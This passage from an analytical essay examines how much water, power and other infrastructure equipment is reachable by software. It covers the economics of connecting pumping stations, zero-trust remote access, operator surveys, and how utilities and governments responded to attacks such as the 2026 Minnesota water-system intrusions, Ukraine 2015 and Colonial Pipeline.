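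Regulatory filings have a different weakness, because the utility writing them wants permission to spend. In July 2025 the Kentucky Public Service Commission approved Kentucky Power's plan to replace all the one-way meters in its territory by the end of 2029, and let the company set up an account to recover the cost. Once the regulator agrees that customers should pay, a utility in that position doesn't need the project to pay for itself.

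### A payback calculation for one pumping station

Few savings have been measured, so a worked example is more useful than another percentage. This one uses an unconnected pumping station in the town from the stock model. The dollar amounts and probabilities are invented, but EPA describes the weekly inspection as typical.

Connecting the station costs $15,000. Remote monitoring then lets the town halve its 52 yearly visits.

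| Yearly effect on the operator | Amount |
|---|---|
| 26 fewer visits at $150 each | +$3,900 |
| 4 fewer emergency call-outs at $400 each | +$1,600 |
| Data plan, licences and upkeep | −$1,000 |
| Net saving | $4,500 |

The link pays for itself in 3.3 years. If visits fall by only a quarter, which is closer to what the rural utility expected, the net saving is $2,550 and payback takes almost six years, still well under the ten years that Boston's water authority assumes for a control system.

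The connection also brings losses. Suppose that in one year out of 50 the link fails unnoticed, and the crew, which has come to rely on the alarm, arrives late to an overflow that costs the town $20,000. The expected loss is $400 a year. If an attacker also gets in once in 200 years and costs the town $60,000 in repairs and overtime, that adds an average of $300 a year. Together, these losses reduce the net saving to $3,800 a year and lengthen payback to 3.9 years, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

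The $15,000 is already spent, so disconnecting would make sense only if the town's expected annual losses from the link exceeded the $4,500 the link saves each year. Outages account for $400 of those losses, so attacks would have to account for more than $4,100. At one attack in 200 years, each attack would have to cost the town more than $820,000. If the cost stayed at $60,000, attacks would have to happen about once every 15 years.

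The threshold is lower for a station that has no link yet. Spread over ten years, the installation costs $1,500 a year, so connecting stops being worthwhile once expected losses exceed $3,000 a year. Between $3,000 and $4,500, the town would neither connect a new station nor disconnect an old one. This seems to be part of why the disconnection rate *q* stays low even among operators who take the danger seriously. The town faces the choice again when the modem and controller wear out, which is when leaving a station unconnected costs the least.

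### When customers bear the loss

The $60,000 includes only the town's own bills. Suppose the same attack also sends sewage into basements and a river, bringing the total damage to $1.2 million. At one attack in 200 years, the expected damage is $6,000 a year, of which the town pays $300. The link then loses $1,900 a year for the town and its residents together ($4,500 − $400 − $6,000), while the town itself still gains $3,800. An operator can therefore be rational and honest about its costs and still keep a connection that makes its community worse off.

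Counting residents' losses from attacks but not from slow repairs would bias the result towards disconnection. Residents also suffer when an unconnected station fails, because nobody sees the blocked pump until the next visit. If that happens once in 20 years and does $40,000 of damage to homes, the link saves residents $2,000 a year. The combined result then rises from a loss of $1,900 to a gain of $100, which a slightly different guess would reverse.

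The town could also keep the link and protect it better. If a private connection with strong login checks cost an extra $1,000 a year and cut the chance of a successful attack to one in 800, the town's own expected loss would fall by only $225, so it would have no financial reason to buy the protection. The expected damage to everyone would fall by $4,500. If a law or an insurer made the town pay for the full damage, counted in both the costs and the benefits of the link, it would buy the protection and keep the station connected, for a combined gain of $3,600 a year. Disconnecting would be better only if an attack did more than about $4 million of damage.

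Making operators liable would mostly lead them to secure their links, at least with numbers like these. The case for disconnection is stronger when one intrusion can reach many sites. A crew can deal with one flooded station but not 40 on the same night, so a simultaneous attack on 40 stations is likely to do more than 40 times the damage of an attack on one. The attackers in Minnesota went after many water systems at once. The difference is extreme with meters, since cutting off one house is a nuisance but cutting off a million at once could destabilise a grid.

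In the German power system, who bears the loss is often a reason for more remote control. The owner of a subsidised solar plant may earn money by feeding in power when the price is negative, and TransnetBW notes that selling this power at a loss burdens the federal budget. A plant that can't be controlled remotely therefore costs everyone else far more than it costs its owner. This is a large part of the argument for requiring owners to install control equipment and fining those who don't.

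### Robots and vehicles

Software can't operate a valve that has only a plain handwheel, however good the network around it is. An owner can replace it with a motorised valve or send a robot to turn the wheel. Robots can therefore make a *task* reachable without any change to the equipment, a route the stock model doesn't include. Similarly, a drone can photograph an old pressure gauge so that software can read it. One robot can also serve many pieces of equipment, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how many tasks they make reachable.

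Most robots work far from any valve or gauge of that kind. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

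IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea. This ratio describes automation in manufacturing and has no counterpart for waterworks or power grids. In the United States, the car industry accounted for 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). IFR's total also doesn't distinguish robots that are on a network from those that aren't. A welding robot may repeat the same program for years, with a worker loading any changes at the machine.

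Robots that work outside production lines are only slightly closer to infrastructure than those on them. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics robots, mainly used to move goods, accounted for 117,500 of these, or 47%, followed by hospitality robots and then cleaning robots. Some of these machines carry linen in hospitals or parcels in freight depots, so critical infrastructure accounts for some of the sales, but IFR's headline categories don't show what share. Sales of medical robots grew 19%.

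Whether robots are rented or sold may matter as much as how many there are. Renting robots as a service is already the dominant business model in the United States, according to IFR. A supplier that remains responsible for a robot has a reason to stay connected to it for updates and fault reports, so rental probably makes robots more reachable than sale does.

IFR also counts about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots for 2025, and notes that most current applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator. The need for an operator hardly matters for reachability, because anyone with the right account can already do the work through a humanoid steered over a network, and better AI would change who steers it.

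Driverless taxis, inspection drones, and remotely run port cranes and mining trucks are more directly relevant to transport, energy and supply chains than factory robots are. IFR's headline totals don't list them separately, and calculating their worldwide shares would require separate counts of all taxis, inspections, cranes and haul trucks. They also change operations in different ways. A port that moves its crane drivers from the cab to an office makes an existing machine operable over a network, much as a modem does for a pump. A driverless taxi replaces a vehicle that needed somebody in it, and its operator usually keeps a remote link so that staff can help when it gets stuck. An inspection drone replaces a climb up a pylon, but it normally adds information rather than putting the service's main function under remote control, as the crane and taxi do.

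The robot boom is real, but it is weak evidence about critical infrastructure because nearly all the counted machines are in factories, with far fewer in warehouses and service businesses. A water utility can go the whole decade without buying one.

### Lifetimes and connection by default

How long equipment lasts determines how often its owner chooses a replacement. American utilities began large smart-meter programmes in the mid-to-late 2000s, and billions of dollars in federal money accelerated them from 2009, according to the EPRI Journal, published by the power industry's research institute. Hernandez (2026), in *The electric meter is growing a brain*, describes that first wave of meters as near retirement. The article is sponsored, and vendors like to call old equipment obsolete, but the dates suggest a working life of roughly 15 to 20 years.

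On that assumption, the 58.5 million smart meters in place at the end of 2014 will all be due for replacement by some point between 2029 and 2034. They equal about 35% of all American meters in 2023. Utilities will therefore have to decide how to replace at least a third of the stock before the mid-2030s, even if they remove no working meters early.

Utilities that replace their smart meters will very likely buy smart meters again. Many cooperatives have replaced first-generation smart meters with more capable ones or plan to, according to NRECA. Hughes (2026), in *Every virtual megawatt needs a meter*, a sponsored article from the American electrical manufacturers' association, expects utilities to replace meters by the millions and argues that flexible use of power depends on them. The association's members would profit from this, but the cooperatives' behaviour and Kentucky Power's plan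 support the same conclusion. Britain is also replacing smart meters with other smart meters, and DESNZ's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) has begun to report these replacements, with figures back to 2022.

For meters, *p*, the fraction of replacements that are reachable, therefore looks close to 100%. The main exception is customers who refuse smart meters. A May 2025 Colorado law requires utilities to tell residential customers before installing a smart meter that they may decline it, and to let them swap an existing one for an ordinary meter. Each replacement round gives customers another chance to refuse, but New England's low share of smart meters is due more to utilities' and regulators' choices than to individual refusals.

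German law pushes *p* up for equipment on customers' premises. VDE FNN, the grid-technology forum of the German electrical engineers' association, identifies three statutes that set requirements for controlling this equipment. A household with no interest in remote control may still have to accept it as a condition of connecting a large solar system to the grid.

Growth also affects the software-reachable share, but the stock model leaves it out. American utilities had 2.2 million more meters in 2023 than in 2022, an increase that didn't require any old meters to wear out. The effect is stronger for factory robots. IFR's figures imply that about 190,000 robots left service in 2025, roughly 4% of the stock at the start of the year, while factories added more than three times as many. In sectors growing this fast, such as solar and battery storage, the software-reachable share depends mostly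 on what owners buy now.

None of this automatically applies to pumps and substations. Their owners buy less often and from more specialised suppliers, and they can leave a controller's network port unused. Building a connection into equipment lowers the cost of connecting it later, which would appear in the model as a higher *r* rather than a higher *p*. For meters, the share can't rise much further, since Berg Insight expects it to reach 91% in the United States by 2030. The larger change over the next decade will be in what utilities can do through meters, as models that accept commands replace those that mostly send readings.

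## Zero-trust designs and what operators report about remote access

A utility that connects a pump has to decide who may use the connection. Its own operators need it, and the pump's maker may need it too, to diagnose faults and update software. A traditional remote login can give the maker's engineers access to the plant's whole network. A zero-trust design gives an engineer access to one machine for one job and then withdraws it. Fewer people can operate a given pump at any moment as a result, but zero trust may well increase the number of software-reachable pumps.

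### One maintenance request

Suppose a controller keeps stopping a pump too early, and the manufacturer's engineer, 500 miles away, needs to change one setting. The utility could give the engineer a login to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into its own network. Once the VPN has checked a password and perhaps a code from a phone, the engineer's laptop works as if it were plugged in at the plant. Unless the utility has built internal barriers, the laptop can send commands to every controller there, and many old controllers execute any command in the right format. The SANS Institute, an American company that trains security staff, points out that a VPN with strong login checks establishes who is connecting but doesn't limit what they do. If nobody closes the account after the job, anyone who steals the password a year later gets the same access.

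Under zero trust, the engineer must connect through a gateway, often a hardened computer called a jump host that sits between the office network and the control network. The engineer first requests access to a specific controller at a set time, and someone at the utility approves the request. At that time, the gateway checks the engineer's identity with a password and a second factor, and checks that the laptop is registered and its software is up to date. If both checks pass, the gateway opens a connection to that one controller for, say, two hours, and allows the engineer to change only the pump's stop level.

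The gateway records the session, and a staff member can cut it off if the engineer starts rewriting the controller's program. The permission expires after two hours. If the job required the controller's own password, the utility can change it automatically so that a stolen copy no longer works.

The controller itself may check nothing in this arrangement. Anyone who reaches its local network by another route, such as a forgotten modem, bypasses all these checks.

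### The American guidance of April 2026

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) applies this design to industrial equipment. CISA wrote it with the Department of War, the Department of Energy, the FBI and the State Department, so it is also US defence guidance. It recommends a jump host as the only entry point for remote users, with multi-factor login, recorded sessions and time-limited access for vendors. But it calls a wholesale transfer of office-style zero trust to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

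The most obvious obstacle is the age of the equipment. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and many controllers predate modern account systems. Some support only one account, which a whole shift of operators shares. Even listing the equipment is risky, because an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. CISA recommends putting the checks around such devices rather than in them, and buying better equipment when the old wears out. But even on newer equipment, owners often leave secure protocols switched off to simplify integration.

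Another obstacle is that encrypting every message adds a delay that some control processes can't tolerate, and an expired certificate could stop a plant. CISA therefore generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption. A signature lets the receiver verify who sent a command and that nobody altered it, but the message stays readable and communication can continue if the certificate expires.

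Operators also need a way in during an emergency, even if the gateway would deny access. The guide calls for closely monitored emergency accounts, which are an obvious target for attackers. It also warns that staff will set up unofficial ways in if approvals are slow. A badly run gateway can therefore lead staff to install modems that bypass it and are then forgotten.

CISA also advises against linking the login systems of the office and the plant. If the gateway accepts office passwords, an intruder who steals one can log in to the gateway and try to reach the pumps from there.

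### Fewer people let in, or more pumps connected

The argument that zero trust shrinks reach is about how many people are connected, not how much equipment can be reached. A town that had given VPN accounts to 15 outside engineers might, after installing a gateway, have none of them connected on most days. The town would be much safer, but all 20 of its connected pumping stations would still be reachable through software.

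The argument that zero trust extends reach applies to stations that are still offline. In the invented payback example, connecting a new station was worthwhile if expected losses from attacks stayed below $3,000 a year. A cautious manager who expects to lose $3,500 a year would therefore leave the station unconnected. If a gateway costs $1,000 a year per station and cuts those losses by three quarters, to $875, connecting the station would bring a net gain of $1,125 a year.

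The same gateway can also prevent a disconnection. If a station's link saves $4,500 a year but its manager expects attacks to cost $5,000 a year, the manager should remove the link. With the gateway, keeping the link yields a gain of $2,250. In the stock model, zero trust therefore raises the connection rate *r* and lowers the disconnection rate *q*.

CISA's guide gives this second argument some support. It calls remote access a major weakness but accepts that widely spread infrastructure may need it. It also tells buyers to avoid products that rely on an air gap or network barriers alone for security. Most products that watch computers for intruders also depend on a link to the vendor's servers. CISA suggests an intermediate server that fetches the updates and passes them on, but on a previously isolated network that server would be a new connection. The guide still treats existing air gaps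 as a useful starting point and says each part of a plant should be able to run without outside networks.

Zero trust could still lower the share if it became a condition of connecting. A small utility that couldn't afford a gateway might then unplug its modems. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey on industrial control systems (ICS), found that 60% of respondents blamed a lack of time, money or staff for not having fully secured their remote access, and 46% blamed old equipment. A rule with no exceptions would be hardest for those organisations to meet, though the guide allows exceptions and substitute protections.

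One can tell which effect is larger by checking whether the utility connects more stations after buying its gateway. Counting accounts can't settle the question, because both arguments predict fewer of them. If the town's gateway still lists the same 20 stations three years later, zero trust has only restricted access. If it lists 28, and similar towns without gateways have connected only two or three more in the same period, zero trust has probably extended software's reach.

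Even that comparison could mislead, because a town that already plans to connect more stations has a reason to buy a gateway first. A deadline imposed from outside would be a better test. Japan's move from separated government networks towards zero trust is fairly close to one, though it involves office systems rather than pumps. Until somebody does the count for OT, I expect voluntary zero trust to raise the reachable share slightly.

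### What operators report

SANS has surveyed industrial security staff since 2017. The 2025 survey had 330 respondents (Christopher, 2025), and the 2026 survey had 696 (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Most of the other 2026 figures come from *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 330 | 696 |
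| Had an OT incident in the past 12 months | 22% | 34% |
| Incidents involving ransomware | 38% | 31% |
| Incidents affecting safety | 8% | 13% |
| Incidents with theft of intellectual property | 6% | 31% |

The rise from 22% to 34% would be too big to be chance if both samples were random, but neither was, and the second was more than twice as large as the first. The fivefold jump in theft of intellectual property suggests that the mix of respondents or the wording of the options changed, as well as attackers' behaviour.

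The 2025 survey asked whether organisations had "any security incidents in your ICS/OT environment in the past 12 months". Those that had could tick several types, and half of them ticked "Unauthorized access (external actor)". The best-known result on remote access, that half of the incidents in the survey began with it, comes from this answer, but the survey didn't quite measure that. The category would also include an intruder who entered through a phishing email to the accounts department and never used a remote-maintenance link. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, a trade-press account, adds that the access often came through third-party maintenance, but Christopher gives no figure for this.

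The 50% also comes from only about 73 organisations, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In 2026 the most common types were ransomware and stolen logins shared between office and plant, at 31% each. External access therefore either fell below its 2025 level or was no longer listed as an option. Remote access is still a plausible leading route. A 2021 survey covered by Security Magazine also found that most intruders came through external connections, mainly remote-access services.

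The figures on protection are more useful for judging zero trust. The 2025 survey asked how fully nine controls covered an organisation's remote access points. Three of them were session recording, real-time approval of sessions, and controls that recognise industrial devices and protocols. At most 13% of respondents had fully installed any one of these controls. The maintenance request described above relies on all three, so few operators can handle one that way at every access point. Operators have connected their equipment without waiting for zero trust, so it can't explain much of the past rise in reach. It could matter more for the equipment still offline, if caution has kept it offline.

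Changes in survey wording make trends hard to follow here too. SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024) found that 75% of respondents had multi-factor login for remote access to industrial sites. A year later, the question distinguished full from partial coverage, and no listed control was fully in place at more than about a third of organisations. A company with multi-factor login at half its sites could truthfully have said yes in 2024, so the lower figures are not evidence that security collapsed.

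No figure measures zero-trust adoption alone. About 32% of respondents in 2025 had started or expanded "zero trust or network segmentation" projects in the previous year, but segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) is much older and doesn't require zero trust.

Cloud use is similarly unclear. Only 17% reported no cloud use, but that answer covered office systems as well as OT, and the other 83% included people who didn't know. A waterworks with cloud email would count as a cloud user even if its pumps ran on a closed network.

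### Who answers, and who pays

People choose whether to answer these surveys, and those who do are probably more interested in security than the average operator. More than half of the 2025 respondents worked for organisations headquartered in the United States. The largest groups worked in energy (20%) and information technology (16%). Water wasn't among the four largest industries, so at most about 30 respondents worked in it, far too few to support estimates about waterworks.

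Security companies also sponsor much of this research. Claroty, which sells protection for industrial and medical equipment, sponsored the 2026 SANS survey and promotes it in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). Sponsorship favours questions about problems the sponsors' products address, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026), 58% of the 2,000 business and technology leaders the company surveyed said an attack had affected their operations within a year. SANS found 34% for incidents of any kind, a broader category that should have produced the higher figure.

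Survey answers also depend on how well respondents know their own plants. In Fortinet's *2026 State of OT and Cybersecurity Report* (2026), the share of organisations rating themselves at the lowest level of process maturity rose from 1% to 5% in a year. Fortinet, another security vendor, attributes the lower ratings to operators understanding their weaknesses better, so security may have improved even though the ratings fell.

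### Whether claimed air gaps are real

An operator can reliably report an air gap only if it knows about every connection. In the 2025 SANS survey, about 31% of respondents had no formal central list of their remote access points. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 68% of critical-infrastructure leaders in another survey couldn't see every connected asset. Operators know especially little about remote sites, where a contractor is most likely to have left a modem. Only 18% of SANS respondents had full or nearly full monitoring coverage at those sites.

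Measurements of real networks don't rely on operators' own reports. Muncaster (2026), in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*, reports that Forescout analysed 47,700 network segments and found that only 13% of those containing OT contained nothing else. The other 87% aren't all segmentation failures, because operators' control screens often run on ordinary computers, and a segment with one of those beside a controller could count as mixed even if it had no outside connection.

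*Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claroty's study of over 45 million devices at more than 30,000 sites. Claroty found 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks, and 3,425 Teslas across all the sites. Employees connect their cars to company Wi-Fi for software updates, so those networks presumably had a route to the internet. But the consoles and cars are a tiny fraction of the devices, and most sites may have none.

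Neither company tested a claimed air gap. To estimate how often such claims are false, inspectors would need a list of sites whose operators say they are isolated, a random sample from it, and permission to search each sampled site for modems, wireless links and cables to the office. Customers of network-monitoring companies are not a representative sample, because a plant with no outside connection has less reason to buy the service. These measurements show that networks are often less separated than good practice requires, and they make claims of isolation less credible, but they don't show what percentage of those claims are false.

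Even a modest percentage would change the measured share. If inspectors found hidden modems at three of the town's 20 supposedly unconnected stations, its reachable share would be 57.5% instead of 50%. The reported share would rise that year even though nobody had connected anything. Real statistics could soon show this effect, because half of the 2025 SANS respondents had recently added or expanded tools for finding equipment on their networks.

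## What operators and governments did after major attacks

After most of the well-known attacks, operators cut some links for hours, days or weeks and then restored them, and governments responded with advice or rules about connecting more safely. These attacks would have raised *q*, the yearly rate of lasting disconnection in the stock model, if they had led operators to leave their equipment disconnected.

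It matters whether the attacker or the owner cut the remote link. Attackers often disable remote control themselves, and outsiders can mistake this for the owner's decision to disconnect.

### The campaign against American water systems

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning that the FBI, CISA and five other federal bodies issued on 7 April, describes earlier attacks on American controllers by hackers linked to Iran. The campaign began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices. The attackers replaced the devices' programs with their own code, and investigators were still finding that code in 2026. Some owners had apparently neither disconnected nor cleaned their controllers more than two years after a well-publicised attack.

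In April the agencies warned that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers at water, energy and local-government sites since at least March. On 22 July they extended the warning to more manufacturers and added that, at one victim, attackers had overridden the instructions that kept equipment within safe limits. The attacks in Minnesota began four days later.

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed controllers, so staff could no longer monitor or command the equipment. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. In Georgia, a pressure drop led to a boil-water advisory for the Clayton County Water Authority's 300,000 customers, though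 service was back within hours. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) lists the known victims.

Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) reports that officials suspected Iran, but the FBI and EPA notice names no culprit. CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* attributes a count of 12 affected states to the FBI and EPA, but their notice says at least seven. The higher number seems to come from an ABC News report of 4 August.

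CISA later gave its own figures of attacks in at least 12 states and more than 100 exposed systems targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with its 30 July alert reporting boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

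Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems. If all hundred systems hit by the campaign disconnected permanently, that would be about 0.2% of the total. In the illustrative stock model, with half of all systems connected, the connected share falls only if more than 5.2% of connected systems, or about 1,290, disconnect permanently in a year. The campaign would have had to lead about a dozen other utilities to disconnect for every one it hit.

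### Plymouth and Braham

Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, lost contact with 14 sewage pumping stations around half past midnight on 27 July. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. To stop the attack, the city's IT staff took the affected equipment off the network while they reconfigured it, a spokesperson told StateScoop. In CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026), the public works director says the city "air-gapped" its systems and ran everything by hand.

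This air gap was very short. City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that crews had restored every affected connection by Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the attack. A week later, the only remaining change was extra manual checks. Plymouth showed that it could isolate its systems well, but the share reachable by software returned to its earlier level.

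Braham, a town of about 1,700 residents, came closer to a lasting disconnection. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack shut down the town's well and treatment plant, leaving it dependent for a time on the water in its tower. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mayor told residents that staff had isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes.

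The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) describes the plant in Braham, Minnesota, as still disconnected from the internet on 4 August, eight days after the attack. One of the two people in Braham's public works department had to be inside the plant to change anything. Eight days is too short to show whether the disconnection was lasting or part of a long repair.

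Staying offline would be expensive for a town that size. At the invented $150 per visit from the pumping-station example, one extra visit a day costs about $55,000 a year, or $32 per resident, while the secure gateway in that example costs $1,000 a year. A town whose staff already visit the plant every day would pay less, and the two workers might make the extra visits by neglecting other jobs. But the mayor said that either another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, which relies heavily on state aid that has stayed flat. A town that can afford neither is tempted to reconnect its old modem.

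Responses elsewhere are less well documented. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to give itself more options, and Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities had taken systems offline and switched to manual mode. On 3 August, a week after the attacks, Forescout still found 22 exposed controllers in the targeted cities, 19 of them on the same mobile network. Forescout couldn't establish that the controllers belonged to the water utilities, so they are weak evidence that victims had reconnected carelessly or never disconnected.

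### What officials meant by "disconnect"

CISA's alert of 30 July told utilities to "Disconnect the PLC from the internet," then told them to route remote access through a VPN or gateway. The FBI and EPA gave similar advice the same day and suggested options for mobile links, including private networks and zero-trust access. These measures end internet exposure but leave the pumps software-reachable.

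CISA published longer guidance on 21 August (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). In it, CISA asks utilities to remove remote access they don't need and send the rest through gateways (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Only the removals lower the software-reachable share, and utilities decide for themselves which links they need.

Many controllers have a physical switch, and the FBI and EPA recommend keeping it in the "run" position, which puts reprogramming out of software's reach. Staff 20 miles away can still monitor the pump, but someone has to drive out and turn the switch before anyone can change the controller's program. This causes little inconvenience because utilities rarely rewrite a pump's program. Measured by function, the software-reachable share would fall slightly if thousands of utilities set the switch to "run", even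 with their modems still connected.

The notice also recommends that utilities replace or isolate equipment that its maker no longer supports. Most owners would probably choose replacement where they could afford it, which would raise *d*, the replacement rate. If most new controllers arrive with a network connection, as the evidence on other equipment suggests, replacing old ones could instead increase the share.

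State agencies mostly passed on warnings and collected reports. Michigan disclosed attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely (Scripps News, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) told utilities to change default passwords at once, check controller programs for tampering and immediately report suspected breaches to state and federal authorities.

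Mobile carriers could have acted faster than thousands of towns, because most exposed American controllers are on the carriers' networks. A carrier can block the ports that industrial protocols use or move a customer to a private network. No carrier appears to have announced doing either. The FBI and EPA addressed their advice to the equipment's owners, some of whom don't know they have a modem.

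### Congress and the small utilities

Existing federal law requires little of a town like Braham. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to computerised controls, write emergency plans and certify to the EPA that they have done so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the assessments and plans are voluntary for smaller systems, which make up 81% of community systems but serve only 7% of the population. Larger systems often fail to comply. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements.

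In March 2023 the EPA told states to examine the security of operational technology during routine inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and skipped the required procedure, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October. The Iranian-linked campaign against Unitronics controllers began the following month.

The 2026 attacks revived the argument over binding standards. On 10 August, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set such standards, which Republicans and the industry have long fought, according to Willson (2026), *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. The bill appears to be the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would give the EPA money and tools for security assessments, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*.

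The water industry no longer opposes every kind of standard. In a letter to Congress that month, the American Water Works Association backed an independent organisation that would write minimum requirements under EPA oversight (AWWA 2026). The power sector already has a similar arrangement, but the Congressional Research Service points out that power networks are interconnected across states, while a failure at one waterworks usually stays local. That weakens the argument for copying the power sector's rules, although the July attackers reached dozens of separate systems in two days.

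The measure with the broadest support was a general water bill, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in July, Legis1 reports. It would pay for security training, allow grants to help small and disadvantaged communities reduce weaknesses, and create a grant programme for digital infrastructure, which could fund new connections. These proposals were still before Congress on 27 August, with a House hearing on water planned for 3 September. As described, they deal with standards, assessments and money, and none orders utilities to disconnect.

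Small utilities' strongest complaint is about money. Congress has created several aid programmes but has not funded all of them. It specified no appropriations for the technical help and small-system projects it authorised in 2018, or for a later programme of advanced-technology grants. The resilience grants it began funding in 2023 go to systems serving at least 10,000 people.

Money alone wouldn't supply the staff. Wright testified to a House committee in May 2026 that smaller systems often have no dedicated cybersecurity staff. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota's water centre, also points to an ageing workforce and competition for engineers. One person in the water sector told Nextgov/FCW that a serious country would hand utilities with exposed controllers to a competent operator. Mergers might well improve security, but a company running 30 distant plants has more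 reason to operate them remotely than a town running one.

### Ukraine, Colonial Pipeline and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours, partly by switching equipment by hand. Two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a report by the US Department of Homeland Security's industrial security team.

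That is the longest loss of remote control in any of these cases, but the companies didn't choose it. The attackers had corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, and the companies had to replace them. The American account recommended isolating control networks and using data diodes for monitoring, but nobody in Ukraine was required to follow this advice.

Ukraine's grid as a whole stayed software-reachable. In December 2016 malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and in April 2022 the national computer emergency team reported stopping an attempt on high-voltage substations. These attacks targeted other companies, so they don't show how the three companies attacked earlier responded. A 2017 framework law gave owners of critical infrastructure security duties but didn't require them to disconnect their systems from the network.

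On 7 May 2021, ransomware reached the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading and restarted it on 12 May. Its chief executive told the Senate that the intruders had used an old remote-access account with no second login check. The federal pipeline-safety regulator later alleged that the company's poor preparation for a manual restart had made the fuel shortages worse.

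Unlike the water attacks, the Colonial shutdown quickly led to binding rules. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, issued two directives within about ten weeks. A revision in July 2022 required the most important operators to separate their office and control networks so that each could keep working safely if attackers compromised the other. Compliance may have removed some links between offices and pipelines, but operators could still run pumps and valves from a distant control room. The rule therefore mainly improved their ability to isolate the networks.

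On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar sites and a large heat-and-power plant in Poland. According to the January 2026 report by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the renewable sites lost communication with the grid operator but kept generating, and customers kept their heating. As in Ukraine, the attackers cut the links by damaging equipment. The government continued with a cybersecurity bill that it was already preparing in order to implement EU law, so it is hard to attribute the bill to the attack.

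CERT Polska's head presented details at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 (Fierce Network, 2026). Cyware (2026) reported that the attackers reached a private mobile network at the heat-and-power plant. American agencies were recommending that kind of network to water utilities the same summer. It keeps out strangers who scan the internet, but an intruder who gets inside may be able to command the equipment as easily as before.

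### Office systems

Organisations sometimes keep office systems offline longer than pumps. The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, found suspicious activity on 25 July 2025 and took its systems down. More than two weeks later, the mayor promised to start restoring them within a week, once 3,500 employees had reset their passwords and had their devices checked (CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*). The city kept its systems down that long so that it could reconnect them safely.

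Going back online is easier when the danger is a software flaw with a known fix. If a news site went offline because of such a flaw, installing the fix would remove the reason for staying offline.

Owners of old controllers that can't check who is sending a command have no fix to wait for, so they must either add protection around the equipment or disconnect it from the network. Disconnecting is an option for a pump because, unlike a news site, it can be useful without being reachable.

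### Why links come back

The pressures after an attack mostly favour reconnection. Residents want normal service, and exhausted crews want to stop driving between stations. The attack is over, and the link would still provide the savings that justified it. Keeping the system disconnected permanently means someone has to keep paying for it, even in years without an attack.

These cases are too few to show how often operators resist that pressure, and they are known because they were dramatic. Reporters visited Plymouth after a week, but hardly anyone will return after two years to check how many modems it still uses. Cities also announce when service is restored, whereas a utility that retires some remote links has no reason to publicize it. The published record is therefore probably biased towards reconnection.

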